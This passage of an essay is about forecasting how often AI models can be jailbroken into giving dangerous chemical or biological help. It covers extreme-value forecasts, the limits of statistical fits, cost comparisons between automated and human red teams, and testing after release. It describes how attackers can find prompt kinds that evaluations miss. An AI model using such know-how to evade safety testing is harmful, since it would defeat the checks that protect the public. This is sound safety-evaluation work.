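Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts to seek information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 prompts and checked them against up to 90,000.

Their forecasts of the riskiest prompt came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk, which is the worse mistake for safety purposes, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

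The misses could be very large, however. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a huge relative error often made little practical difference. But a company that relies on a single forecast can't know whether that forecast is badly wrong.

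All these tests drew the evaluation prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and the attackers didn't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why this matters. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes a model comply. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. If this kind behaves differently from everything in the test, the highest test scores give no information about it, and the line fitted to those scores will be too low.

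Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction on real conversations. They took user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely the riskiest one was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. An offensive first word is very different from help with a weapon, but the prompts came from real users rather than a single program.

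One proposal is to train models so that the forecasts become more accurate. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but it seems less promising against attackers, who can look for the kinds of prompt that the training left out.

Statistical models of repeated tries have similar problems. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied a variant of the beta distribution method from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* to one jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on almost every try for some requests, and rarely or never for many others. No single beta curve has that shape, and even the modified version didn't fit the results of the researchers' 100 tries. They sensibly declined to predict results for more tries than that.

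### Dividing a fixed budget

Good–Turing estimates are more dependable for comparing searches than for judging a model. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) studies how to divide requests among several sources to find as many new items as possible. For each source, its algorithm divides the number of relevant items seen once by the number of requests so far to estimate the chance that the next request will produce something new.

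Testers could use the same idea and add costs. Here are two imaginary searches of the same model:

| | Automated attacker | Human red team |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts so far | 10,000 | 500 |
| Kinds of successful attack seen once | 20 | 15 |
| Estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new kind | 0.2% | 3% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $20 |
| Expected cost of the next new kind | $50 | $667 |

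Human testers are 15 times as likely as automated search to find a new kind of attack on each attempt, but for now automated search finds new kinds more cheaply. Its chance of finding one will fall as fewer remain within its reach. Once that chance is below about 0.015% per attempt, the next dollar is better spent on human testers. If testers don't pool the two lists when they count new kinds, they'll pay twice for the same discovery.

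The calculation treats every new kind of attack as equally valuable, which is wrong when people find flaws like the ones in ChatGPT Agent. A company would be wise to reserve part of the budget for human testers regardless of the cost comparison, and to let them choose their own targets.

Extreme-value forecasts can also guide spending. Jones and colleagues imagined a tester who wanted to find the single most dangerous prompt and could buy either many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The advantage is modest, but the forecasts come from small, inexpensive pilot runs.

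Known attacks should come first because they are easy to replay, followed by the automated search and the human testers. The held-out attack families should come last, after developers have patched what the earlier tests found. If the model does badly on them, the company can still delay the release and fix the model, but it will need new families to find out whether the fix worked.

### Testing after release

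After a model is released, testers no longer have to guess what attackers will try. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards already continued past a launch. It began in May 2025 and ran through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. Each time the testers broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the testers tried again.

Forecasting can also continue once a model is in live use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest-risk prompts as a running measure of how close the model is to a serious failure. Using real traffic removes part of the sampling problem, but attackers will still change their methods, and a company has to respect its users' privacy when it reads their prompts.

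Release also allows a better held-out test than any a laboratory can design. A company could keep a copy of each system as launched, with its original safeguards, and test it against every jailbreak that appears over the next six months. The company could not have trained the system on those attacks, and real attackers would have chosen them. Comparing the results with the robustness figure in the original safety report would show how well that figure predicted robustness to later attacks. Patches to the live system wouldn't affect the comparison, and the company could publish it once the patches were in place.
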